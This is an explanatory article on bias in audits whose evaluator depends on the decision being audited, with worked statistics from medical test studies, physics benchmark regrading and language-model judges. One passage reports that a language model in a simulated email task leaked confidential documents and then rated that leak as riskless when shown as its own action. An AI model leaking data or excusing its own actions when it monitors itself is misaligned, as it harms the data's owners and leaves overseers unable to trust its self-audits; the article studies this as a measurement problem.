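# Bias in audits whose evaluator depends on the decision being audited

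## What does it mean for an audit's evaluator to depend on the decision?

An audit of a decision is a later check on whether the decision was right. Someone compares past decisions with second opinions, test results, an answer key or a written standard, and counts how often they agree. Companies audit their managers' choices, laboratories audit their examiners' findings, and developers of language models audit the models' answers, often using another model as the checker. The count is informative only if the check could have contradicted the decision. A bias arises when the decision influenced who did the checking, what the checker knew, or where the checker was likely to make mistakes.

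Suppose a manager rejects a proposal, then asks the strictest colleague in her department whether that was right. The colleague says it was. If she had accepted the proposal, she would have asked a lenient colleague, who would have approved of that too. Both colleagues are honest and apply their usual standards. But when a proposal is good enough for the lenient colleague and too weak for the strict one, the manager hears that she was right whichever decision she made, so she learns nothing from their agreement. Her audit can still catch some mistakes, such as rejecting a proposal that even the strict colleague would have accepted.

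An audit's evaluator depends on the decision if the same evaluator, with the same information, would not have judged the case had the decision gone the other way. This is true of the manager's audit. It would not be true if she had named the colleague before making up her mind, even if she had named the strict one. A strict colleague named in advance would still fault some sound acceptances, but the severity of the audit would no longer depend on her decision.

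### The basic terms

The original decision is the judgment, answer or action that someone later audits. The reference evaluator is the person, test, model or standard that the audit compares it with. An evaluator is decision-dependent if the original decision influenced which evaluator was used, what information it had or what errors it made. The truth is whether the original decision was right, which can differ from the evaluator's verdict. The truth is fairly definite for a physics problem, but for a proposal it may be only what a well-informed judge with plenty of time would conclude.

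The agreement rate, the share of audited decisions that the evaluator endorses, is easy to confuse with the error-detection rate, the share of wrong decisions that the evaluator flags. Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an evaluator endorses 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The agreement rate is 88%, although only 80% of the decisions were right. The error-detection rate is 40%, because the evaluator flagged 8 of the 20 wrong decisions. A perfect evaluator would have produced an agreement rate of 80% and an error-detection rate of 100%, so replacing a poor evaluator with a good one can lower the agreement rate. Anyone can calculate the agreement rate from the audit's records, but calculating the error-detection rate requires independent evidence of which decisions were wrong, which is probably why audits report it less often.

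In medical testing, sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. For an evaluator looking for wrong decisions, sensitivity is the error-detection rate, and specificity is the share of right decisions it does not flag (76 of 80 in the example, or 95%). Medical researchers more often apply both terms to the first test and measure how well its results match the reference. That calculation treats the reference as the truth, so any influence of the first result on the reference affects the measured sensitivity and specificity.

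### Five ways a decision can influence its own audit

The decision may determine whether anyone checks the case, which statisticians call partial verification. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six sets of physics problems on which language models had scored poorly. The decisions being audited were the marks automatic graders had given the models' answers. To save time, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had failed every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6-Sol, in four of the six sets. Of 250 such questions, they attributed 12 failures to the model; the rest were due to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. This is strong evidence that the graders failed good answers, but it doesn't show how often they passed bad ones, because the physicists never saw questions from these four sets on which the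 grader had accepted even one of the model's attempts.

Selective auditing can also make quality look worse than it is. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all cases scoring above 0.5 are audited but almost none below. If true quality equals the score, the real average is 0.5, but the audited cases average about 0.75. If true quality equals one minus the score, the real average is still 0.5, but the audited cases average about 0.25.

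Even when every case is checked, the decision may determine who or what checks it. The manager's choice of colleague is one example. Another is differential verification, in which the first result determines which test a case receives. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* re-examines research on whether police officers can tell which drug a person has taken. In one of the studies, the researchers ran blood tests for methaqualone and mescaline only when the officer had predicted those drugs. If the officer missed mescaline, there was no mescaline test to reveal the mistake.

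Even a fixed checker may know different things depending on the decision. A second examiner knows the first examiner's conclusion in open verification but not in blind verification. Something similar happens in a self-audit, where the evaluator is the decider or a copy of the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of an action presented by the user in a new conversation with its ratings of the same action when it appeared as the model's own earlier turn. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of real leaks of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the new conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Self-attribution bias is this tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The difference came from the layout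 of the conversation, as telling the model outright that it was the author had little effect by itself.

Checker and decider may also make the same mistakes, and here a little algebra helps. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) considers a developer who uses an automated judge to choose among candidate AI systems and then has a second grader audit the winner. Write b(c) for the amount by which the judge overrates candidate c, perhaps because it scores long or plausible answers too high. The audit grader's error is

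α(c) = λ·b(c) + ξ(c),

where ξ is leftover error that averages zero for every system the developer might select. The coefficient λ measures how much of the judge's bias the grader shares: 0 if the grader's errors are unrelated to that bias, 1 if the grader is the same judge used in the same way. Averaged over the selected systems, ξ drops out, and the audit overrates them by λ times the judge's own bias. If the judge overrates its winners by 10 points and λ is 0.6, the audit overrates them by 6. The winners also tend to be candidates with a large b, since being overrated helps a candidate win. A grader from a different model family does not guarantee a small λ, because different families can have the same bias.

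The counterfactual question alone does not reveal errors that the judge and the grader share. If the developer had rejected the winner, the same grader could still have scored it with the same information, and would have made the same error. Whatever misled the judge also misleads the grader, so the dependence comes from a common cause. To find shared errors, auditors also have to ask whether the evaluator tends to go wrong on the same cases as the decider.

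Finally, the standard may change after the decision. On the four sets of physics problems where the experts reviewed only failures, they also removed the questions they found defective, so every question they removed was one the model had failed. The physics portion of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, shrank from 202 questions to 116. Removing 86 questions on which a model had no accepted answers would raise a score of 47% to about 82% without any change in its answers. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The comparison is rough because the runs used in the audit were separate from the scored runs.

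Each removal was reasonable, and Ansari and colleagues point out that the model's answer to an excluded question was often correct and the answer key wrong. But nobody searched for defects among the questions the model had passed. On the other two sets, the experts audited questions regardless of how the model had answered, repaired nearly all the faulty ones and dropped only three. The model scored about 87% on both, so the finding that it is good at such problems does not depend on the one-sided check.

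Correcting a wrong answer key is good, but it is a problem if the key would not have been corrected had the answers come out differently. A similar problem occurs in medicine, where 16 of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns apparently set their cut-off values after the results were in, according to *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*.

Reviewers of medical studies already look for most of these problems. They use QUADAS-2, a standard checklist whose questions appear in *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, to ask whether every patient received the reference check, whether all received the same one, whether the person reading it knew the first result, and whether the researchers had fixed any threshold beforehand. None of the questions covers errors that both tests share, so a study can pass the whole checklist and still have that problem.

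### Random error, dishonesty and hindsight

A tired evaluator makes mistakes that don't depend on the decision. These mistakes usually make a good decider look worse, because the evaluator wrongly faults some right decisions, but a panel of independent evaluators will cancel many of them out. When the evaluator depends on the decision, the two typically agree more often. A larger panel doesn't help if the manager picks its members in the same way, because ten strict colleagues will back her rejection as readily as one.

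Nobody has to be dishonest, since the manager may sincerely believe that the strict colleague is the best judge of weak proposals. Memory can have a similar effect. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* gives the example of an auditor who has argued that a client should retain her firm because she can help it succeed. Those arguments then come to mind more easily and probably influence her later judgment of the client. The example extrapolates from experiments on anchoring, the influence of a first figure on later estimates, and not from measurements of auditors. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that the effect they found in language models has the same causes as deliberate collusion between models.

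Evaluators sometimes have less innocent motives. In the experiment reported in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, participants audited a supplier's social-responsibility practices. Those whom the supplier had both chosen and paid reported more leniently, especially when the signs pointed to poor practices, yet they were no more likely to believe that the practices were good. They seem to have been returning a favour. An audit can therefore be biased whether or not evaluators report what they believe, and checking their honesty will detect the bias only when they don't.

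Hindsight is a different problem, though it also distorts reviews of past decisions. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. The related outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how things turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people a story about a bypass operation that would relieve a heart patient's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Each person read that the operation had either succeeded or failed, then rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed the effect.

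Knowing the outcome can also affect how professionals judge a decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions out of 10. The case descriptions differed only in a final sentence about the outcome. The supervisors gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

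Both experiments kept the decision the same and varied the outcome. Testing for a decision-dependent evaluator requires keeping the case the same and varying the decision. The remedies also differ. Aiyer and colleagues describe an unbiased reviewer as one who uses only the information the decision-maker had at the time, and hiding the outcome from the reviewer does much to achieve that. It would not help in the manager's case, because the strict colleague can endorse the rejection before anyone knows what became of the proposal.

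## How far can choosing the evaluator after the decision inflate agreement?

A manager who takes her rejections to a strict colleague and her acceptances to a lenient one hears more agreement than she would if she picked the colleague by coin toss. How much more depends on how often each colleague accepts, not on how good her decisions are.

To calculate the effect, write D for the original decision and Y for the truth, each of which is either yes or no. A selection rule s names an evaluator for each decision: s(yes) checks the cases she decided yes, and s(no) checks the cases she decided no. The agreement rate is

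agreement(s) = Σ_d P(D = d) · P(evaluator s(d) says d | D = d),

where the sum runs over d = yes and d = no, and the vertical bar means "given that". In words, multiply the share of yes decisions by the chance that their evaluator also says yes, do the same for the no decisions, and add the two results. The truth Y doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because a competent evaluator endorses right decisions more often than wrong ones.

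### One lenient evaluator and one strict one

Suppose a decider judges 2,000 cases, half of them truly yes and half truly no, and is right 70% of the time in each half. She makes 1,000 yes decisions and 1,000 no decisions, and in each group 700 are right and 300 are wrong. The lenient evaluator, A, says yes to 95% of the true yes cases and 40% of the true no cases. The strict evaluator, B, says yes to 60% of the true yes cases and 5% of the true no cases. Neither evaluator knows what she decided, and among cases with the same true answer, neither is more likely to say yes to the ones she said yes to.

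Of the 1,000 yes decisions, A would endorse 785 (665 right and 120 wrong) and B would endorse 435 (420 right and 15 wrong). For the no decisions, the totals swap because B is more likely than A to say no, so B would endorse 785 and A would endorse 435.

The agreement rate is 61% if every case goes to A, if every case goes to B, or if a coin toss picks the evaluator for each case. It rises to 78.5% if A checks the yes decisions and B checks the no decisions, which we call the flattering rule. The opposite assignment, the harsh rule, sends yes decisions to B and no decisions to A, and gives 43.5%. The coin-toss rate is the average of the rates under these two rules.

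| | Random assignment | Flattering rule | Harsh rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 61% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 77.5% | 60% | 95% |
| Right decisions flagged | 22.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Objections that are correct | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| Agreement rate if the decider had flipped a coin | 50% | 67.5% | 32.5% |

The flattering rule raises agreement partly by missing mistakes. It sends every wrong yes to A and every wrong no to B, and each evaluator objects to only 60% of the mistakes they receive. The other evaluator would have objected to 95% of them. Under random assignment, each mistake is equally likely to go to either evaluator, so on average they object to 77.5%.

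The bottom row is probably the most worrying, because it shows that agreement rates can rank someone who flips a coin above a competent decider. The coin-flipper gets 67.5% agreement under the flattering rule, which is more than the competent decider gets under random assignment.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

The flattering rule adds 17.5 percentage points for the competent decider and 17.5 for the coin-flipper. In general, compared with tossing a fair coin to pick the evaluator,

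extra agreement = ½ · [P(A says yes) − P(B says yes)],

where both probabilities cover all cases, including the ones that the evaluator never saw. After a yes decision, the flattering rule always uses A, whereas random assignment uses A half the time. The rule therefore gains half of A's lead in yes verdicts on those cases. After a no decision it always uses B, who says no more often than A by exactly the margin by which A says yes more often, so it gains half of that margin too. Weighting the two gains by how common each decision is gives half of A's lead over all cases. In the example, A would say yes to 67.5% of cases and B to 32.5%, and half the difference is 17.5 points.

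In cases where A would say yes and B would say no, the flattering rule guarantees agreement whatever the decision was, while random assignment produces agreement half the time. Where both evaluators would give the same verdict, the choice of evaluator doesn't affect agreement. Any cases where A would say no and B would say yes offset some of the gain, because the flattering rule guarantees disagreement on them.

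The formula needs no assumption about who is right. In the example, A and B each give the correct verdict on 77.5% of cases and differ only in the direction of their mistakes. The formula does assume that each evaluator would give the same verdict on a case whatever the decision had been. If the evaluator knows the decision and leans towards it, agreement is inflated further.

Evaluators in actual use differ enough for this to matter. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge the same customer-support conversations. GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge to 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B. Nobody in the study chose a judge after seeing a decision. But if a reviewer had sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into passes and failures, then checked the passes with Gemma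 and the failures with GPT-5.5, the agreement rate would have been 12.4 percentage points higher than under random assignment between the two judges, even if the reviewer had sorted the conversations by coin flip.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model in the study, pass rates ranged only from 1.2% to 4%, so choosing between the most and least lenient judges would have added at most 1.4 points. Choosing the evaluator has little effect when nearly every case is clear, because it is hard to find one who will back the wrong answer.

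Choosing the evaluator after the decision also inflates agreement less when the evaluators are accurate. An evaluator's yes-rate can differ from the true share of yes cases by no more than its error rate. The yes-rates of two evaluators who are each wrong 3.5% of the time can therefore differ by at most 7 points, and choosing between them adds at most 3.5 points to agreement. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had roughly this error rate. Ten models received 600 answers to very hard questions, together with the correct answers, and judged whether each answer was right. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, they were 96.5% accurate on average.

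Yet the judges' mistakes ran in different directions. On 124 questions where at least 90% of the judges agreed but not all did, every error by GPT-5.5 was a rejection of a good answer, and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was an acceptance of a bad one. On the 47 most ambiguous questions, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time on average. If one judge in such a pair were always the more lenient, choosing between them after the decision could add about 18 percentage points to agreement. A low average error rate is therefore little reassurance when an audit concentrates on hard cases. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of them agreed.

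In the same experiment, wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. An auditor could therefore reproduce part of the effect with a single model by changing its prompt after a yes decision.

How much the choice matters also depends on the mix of cases. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the checkers approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The best at rejecting invalid feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of it and approved 83.8% of the valid feedback. If g is the share of feedback that is valid, a checker's yes-rate is

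g · (share of valid feedback approved) + (1 − g) · (share of invalid feedback approved).

About 92.5% of the feedback was valid. A checker that approved 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback would approve 94.4% overall, compared with 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing between the two by the flattering rule would raise agreement by 6.7 points. If only half the feedback had been valid and the checkers had approved valid and invalid feedback at the same rates as before, the increase would have been about 10 points.

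### What a flattering audit can still tell the decider

Under the flattering rule, the evaluators flag only 5% of right decisions, compared with 22.5% under random assignment. The decider hears fewer correct objections and far fewer incorrect ones. In the example, random assignment produces 780 objections, of which 465 are correct. The flattering rule produces 430, of which 360 are correct. An objection under the flattering rule is therefore correct 84% of the time instead of 60%, so she should take it more seriously.

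In political science, *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) similarly argues that leaders can learn from biased advisers, because an unexpected recommendation from one of them warns of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. A lenient colleague's objection to a proposal is this kind of warning. Her approval is less informative, and the manager will hear it much more often.

Youden's J, a common summary of a checker's usefulness, is 55 points in all three columns of the table above. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) uses it to score language models that review database queries, taking the share of correct queries they accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept. For an audit, this equals the share of wrong decisions flagged minus the share of right decisions flagged. The flattering rule lowers both shares by the same number of points, so it misses more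 mistakes but raises fewer false alarms. Whether that is a bad exchange depends on how harmful each error is. If a missed mistake is much worse than a needless second look, the decider should want the harsh rule.

The error lies in reading the agreement rate as accuracy. For a decider who is right a fraction q of the time, in the example,

- under the flattering rule, agreement = 0.40 + 0.55q;
- under random assignment, agreement = 0.225 + 0.55q.

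At q = 0.7, the flattering audit overstates her accuracy by 8.5 points, while the randomly assigned one understates it by 9. Random assignment removes the inflation from choosing the evaluator, but not the effect of the evaluators' ordinary mistakes. An auditor who knows the error rates can solve either equation for q, but can't determine q from an agreement rate alone.

The flattering rule can even understate accuracy. If the decider is right more than about 89% of the time, the evaluators object to more of her good decisions than they endorse bad ones, so measured agreement falls below her accuracy. A perfect decider would get 95% agreement. Inflation always means higher agreement than the same evaluators would have given under random assignment, and whether that agreement also exceeds the decider's accuracy depends on how often she is right.

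### When the choice of evaluator lowers agreement

The harsh rule lowers agreement by the same 17.5 points, so a decider who is right 70% of the time gets 43.5% agreement. An organisation might have good reasons to adopt such a rule. For example, a lender might send approved loans to its strictest risk officer and rejected applicants to a sympathetic appeals officer. With the error rates in the example, the two officers would catch 95% of the wrong decisions but also dispute 40% of the right ones, so even a perfect loan officer would get only 60% agreement. Someone who took that figure for her accuracy would make the same mistake as the manager, but would underestimate accuracy instead of overestimating it.

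In medicine, checks for the same disease can have different thresholds. For suspected appendicitis, doctors can examine the removed appendix under a microscope or wait to see whether the patient recovers. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues) reports that the microscope reveals even a few inflamed cells, while waiting probably classifies more patients as not having appendicitis. If researchers use the microscope for patients who test positive and wait on those who test negative, each result goes to the check more likely to confirm it. This is the flattering rule, though the researchers may have chosen it only to spare patients surgery.

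O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Verification bias*, call the impact of using two reference tests "less clear-cut" than that of leaving some patients unchecked. They say the effect on a test's measured sensitivity and specificity depends on how accurate the two reference tests are relative to each other. The agreement rate rises if the check that returns yes more often is used after yes decisions, and falls if it is used after no decisions.

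### Asking until someone agrees

The decider doesn't need to know which colleagues are lenient. She can ask one, and if he objects, ask another, stopping when someone endorses her decision. Suppose each evaluator independently endorses a wrong decision with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of three endorses it is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 1 − 0.512 = 48.8%.

If she reports only the last answer, the error-detection rate falls from 80% to 51.2%. With up to ten evaluators, she would find an endorsement for 89% of her wrong decisions.

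Suppose the same evaluators endorse a right decision with probability 0.8. Asking up to three raises that chance to 99.2%. The agreement rate then rises from 62% to 84% for a decider who is right 70% of the time, and from 50% to 74% for a coin-flipper. Youden's J falls from 60 points to about 50, so the audit also becomes worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

Much of the damage comes from leaving out the objections. If the first person she asks endorses the decision, the probability that it is right is about 90%. If two people object before a third endorses it, the probability is 37%, below the 70% she started with, because the endorsement cancels only one of the objections. The final endorsement looks the same in both cases unless the record includes the earlier answers.

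Ullah and Serwadda study the opposite policy, accepting a query only if every model on a committee endorses it. They chose it because a wrong query can silently corrupt later analyses, whereas a good query that is rejected just goes to a human. They find that small unanimous committees of strong models can reduce false acceptances while still passing many good queries. Three of the independent evaluators above would unanimously endorse a wrong decision 0.8% of the time and a right one 51% of the time.

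These figures change a good deal when evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a model that works here too. Each case has its own probability of misleading an evaluator, and a correlation ρ describes how much that probability varies from case to case. At ρ = 0, every wrong decision has the same 20% chance of winning each endorsement. At ρ = 1, a fifth of the wrong decisions fool everyone and the rest fool no one. In between, with s = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all three evaluators object to a wrong decision is

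0.8 · (0.8s + 1)/(s + 1) · (0.8s + 2)/(s + 2).

| Correlation between evaluators' errors | At least one of three endorses a wrong decision | All three endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.39 | 35.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.70 | 27.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.95 | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The correlations in the middle rows are realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models from seven families, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Yang and colleagues asked one model the same question several times and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. On one set of questions, their formula predicted the accuracy of majority votes among such repeated answers with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with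 7.8 when assuming independence. These correlations cover all of a judge's mistakes, not just endorsements of wrong decisions, so the table is only a rough guide.

When evaluators' errors are correlated, asking another evaluator after an objection is less effective, because the next one will probably object too. Asking the same Qwen3 model three times would add about one percentage point to the 20% chance of a false endorsement. But correlation also makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence that a decision is right. All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The two-evaluator formula doesn't change when A's errors correlate with B's, because only one of them checks each case. If the evaluators also share the decider's errors, they will endorse more of her wrong decisions, however she chooses the evaluator.

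## How do statisticians handle checks that depend on the first result?

Doctors often have good reasons to let a first test decide who gets a second one. De Groot and colleagues give two examples. Doctors can biopsy a bright spot on a scan, but if the scan shows nothing, they have no site to biopsy. Angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels after an injection of dye, is risky enough that doctors now consider it unethical for patients whose earlier results make a lung clot unlikely. This practice is sensible for patients, but it makes it harder for researchers to measure how accurate the first test is. In these accuracy studies, the first test's result is the original decision and the confirming test is the reference evaluator.

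### Checking only some of the patients

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test for an illness that 100 of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The other 830 patients test negative, and 20 of them are ill. Researchers give an accurate confirming test to all 170 patients who tested positive, but to only 83 of those who tested negative, picked at random. A typical sample of 83 would contain 2 ill patients and 81 healthy ones.

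If the researchers leave out the other 747 patients, they count 82 ill patients, of whom the test flagged 80, and report a sensitivity of 97.6%. They also count 171 healthy patients, of whom the test cleared 81, and report a specificity of 47.4%. The test then appears to find almost all ill patients but to clear fewer than half of healthy ones.

The agreement rate is also wrong, but in this example it is too low. The two tests agree on 161 of the 253 checked patients, or 64%, although the first test was right about 890 of the 1,000, or 89%. The rate is low because the researchers checked all of the positive results, which are wrong much more often than the negative ones here.

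The partial check still gives the right predictive values for the test. Of the patients who tested positive, 47% are ill, and of the checked patients who tested negative, 98% are healthy, just as in the full group. These values stay unbiased as long as checking depends only on the first result, so a partial check can show how often a negative result is correct. To find what share of ill patients the test misses, the researchers also have to account for how many negatives they didn't check.

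The first published correction does exactly this. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) credits it to Begg and Greenes, who published it in 1983. They assume that illness is as common among the unchecked negatives as among the checked ones. Since 2 of the 83 checked negatives are ill, about 20 of all 830 must be. In general,

sensitivity = P(+) · P(ill | +, checked) / [P(+) · P(ill | +, checked) + P(−) · P(ill | −, checked)],

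where + and − are the results of the first test. In the example, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 80%.

Inverse-probability weighting also gives this answer. Each checked patient counts as one divided by the chance of being checked, so a positive counts once and a negative counts ten times. The 2 ill negatives become 20, the 81 healthy negatives become 810, and the sensitivity and specificity return to 80% and 90%. The weights are often much closer to one. In a table that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* reanalyzes, 109 of the 111 patients with one combination of results had received the check, so 8 ill patients in that group count as 8.15.

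Leaving out unchecked patients may have misled doctors about a common screening test for bowel cancer that looks for traces of blood in stool. Researchers often give colonoscopies only to people who test positive. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the test's pooled sensitivity was 70% in studies with verification bias and 36% in studies without it. Specificity was 88% with the bias and 96% without. Both differences are in the same direction as in the example. The studies may also have differed in other ways, so verification bias may not explain the whole gap.

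### What the correction assumes

Both methods use the checked patients as stand-ins for the unchecked ones. This works if, among patients with the same recorded information, those who are ill are as likely to be checked as those who aren't. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". The name is confusing because doctors may choose whom to check deliberately, as long as their reasons are recorded.

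Suppose doctors also check every patient who tested negative but has a worrying symptom, and that this group contains 10 ill patients and 10 healthy ones. They check a random tenth of the remaining negatives, which adds 1 ill patient and 80 healthy ones. Of the 101 negative patients checked, 11 are ill.

Without any correction, the estimated sensitivity is 88%. If the researchers know about the symptom, they can count each patient who has it once and each of the others ten times, which gives 20 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 80%. If nobody recorded the symptom, they will apply the rate of 11 in 101 to all 830 negatives and estimate 90 missed cases, which gives a sensitivity of 47%, much further from the correct figure than the uncorrected estimate.

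In real studies, the reasons why some people are checked and others aren't sometimes go unrecorded. De Groot and colleagues describe a prostate cancer study in which 54 of the 145 men who qualified for an ultrasound and biopsy didn't have them, for unknown reasons. Researchers can't tell from the data whether those 54 differed from the others, because that would require the missing results. They can only collect as much information as possible about why doctors order checks, then see how much the answer changes under different assumptions about what they missed.

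With enough information, statisticians can apply the Begg-Greenes method within groups of similar patients. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, on a needle test for breast cancer, describes a version that accounts for imaging and clinical findings. Another method, multiple imputation, fills in each missing result several times with plausible values and combines the answers, so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty about those values. De Groot and colleagues recommend correcting even when few results are missing, and cite work in which imputation gave less biased answers than leaving out patients with missing results, even when there were many such patients. That is probably good advice when the records are detailed, but the symptom example shows that it can't hold everywhere.

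A correction can also rest on very few patients. In the original example, the corrected sensitivity depends on the 2 ill patients among the 83 checked negatives. If the sample had happened to include 3, the corrected sensitivity would have been 73%. The sample had about a 12% chance of including none, which would have made the figure 100%. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a real study of a virus test for cervical cancer that reported a sensitivity of 100%. Counting one patient as a missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

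Weighting cannot correct the bias if researchers check no negatives at all. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, two of the three studies of police drug evaluations ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation. Reweighting those people's results cannot show how many drug users the officers let pass. Similarly, the physicists who reviewed only the answers that automatic graders had failed could not tell how many wrong answers the graders had passed.

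### Different checks after different results

Researchers often give cases with a negative first result a cheaper or safer check instead of leaving them unchecked. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a study of whether D-dimer, a blood test that detects fragments of dissolving clots, can rule out clots in the deep veins of the leg. Patients with a positive result had an ultrasound scan, while those with a negative result had three months of routine follow-up. The follow-up could miss a clot that cleared up without symptoms, and the study would then record the negative blood test as correct.

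In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose that everyone who tests negative gets follow-up, but the follow-up finds only 10 of the 20 illnesses that the test missed. The researchers then calculate a sensitivity of 80/90, or 88.9%, instead of 80/100, or 80%. Specificity rises only from 90% to 90.1%, and the agreement rate from 89% to 90%. An auditor who looked only at the agreement rate would hardly notice that half of the missed illnesses were not counted.

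Using follow-up only for the negatives gives the wrong answer even if follow-up is the better standard. One might argue that it is better because a clot that disappears by itself hardly matters. De Groot and colleagues similarly suggest that, in appendicitis, what matters most in practice may be whether a patient would recover without surgery. Suppose half of all the illnesses would clear up unnoticed, including half of those the test found. If follow-up could be the standard for everyone, 50 patients would count as ill and the test would have flagged 40 of them, so its sensitivity would be 80%, the same as with the scan alone. The figure of 88.9% comes only from mixing the two standards.

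The bias can easily go the other way, because follow-up may also count some healthy people as ill, for example if they develop a new clot weeks after the blood test. Each then looks like a case the test missed. In the example, follow-up fails to detect 10 of the test's real misses, so if it wrongly labels 11 of the 810 healthy negatives as ill, the apparent sensitivity falls below the true 80%. The direction of the bias depends on which mistake is more common in the second check, and researchers often don't know. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in medical research, notes that some reviews have found that mixed reference tests inflate accuracy, while others have found an effect on specificity but not sensitivity.

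A lapse in one study allowed a direct test of the effect. The study examined whether patients with an injured elbow can skip an X-ray if they can straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Those who could were supposed to receive a phone call after 7 to 10 days, and to return for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. But 181 of the patients who could straighten their arms had X-rays. De Groot and colleagues used those results to estimate what X-rays would have shown in the whole group. They estimated that the chance that a patient who could straighten the arm had no fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the test.

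This estimate assumes that the 181 patients were typical of everyone who could straighten the arm. If they had X-rays because their injuries looked worse, the corrected figure understates the test's accuracy. De Groot and colleagues advise researchers to report accuracy separately for each reference test, so that readers can at least see which check produced each number.

### When the first result becomes part of the reference

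Statisticians call it incorporation bias when the first result helps determine the final diagnosis. Suppose a hospital gives everyone both the first test and the confirming test, and records patients as ill if either is positive. The 90 healthy patients whom the first test flagged now count as ill. The hospital's records show 190 ill patients, of whom the first test flagged 170, and 810 healthy patients, all of whom it cleared. The first test's apparent sensitivity is 89.5%, its apparent specificity is 100%, and the agreement rate is 98%.

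Flagging patients by coin flip would score nearly as well under this rule. It would flag 500 patients, all of whom would count as ill, so its results would differ from the records only for the 50 ill patients it missed. Its agreement rate would be 95%, with an apparent sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 100%.

Few hospitals would adopt such a crude rule. More often, a panel of doctors reads the whole file, including the first result, and gives that result some weight. The bias is then smaller but harder to calculate, because nobody knows how much weight the panel gave the first result.

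Researchers can legitimately combine several tests into one reference standard if the test under study isn't one of them. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, by Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, describes a study of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. The study's researchers worried that a laboratory culture alone would miss some infections, so they counted patients as infected if either microscopy or culture was positive. Ideally, researchers choose such a rule before the study begins and give every patient the same component tests, so that the first result doesn't influence which tests are used or how they are combined.

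### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, uses a third test to decide which result is right when a new test disagrees with an older, imperfect one, then corrects the older test's results accordingly. The third test is used only after a disagreement, much as the manager asks another colleague only after the first one objects.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical tests, advises companies against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree and then revising the results. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. The new test and the old one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The researchers use an accurate reference test on the other 9, and it matches the new test for 8 of them. They change the old test's results for those 8 patients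 and report agreement on 219, or 99.5%.

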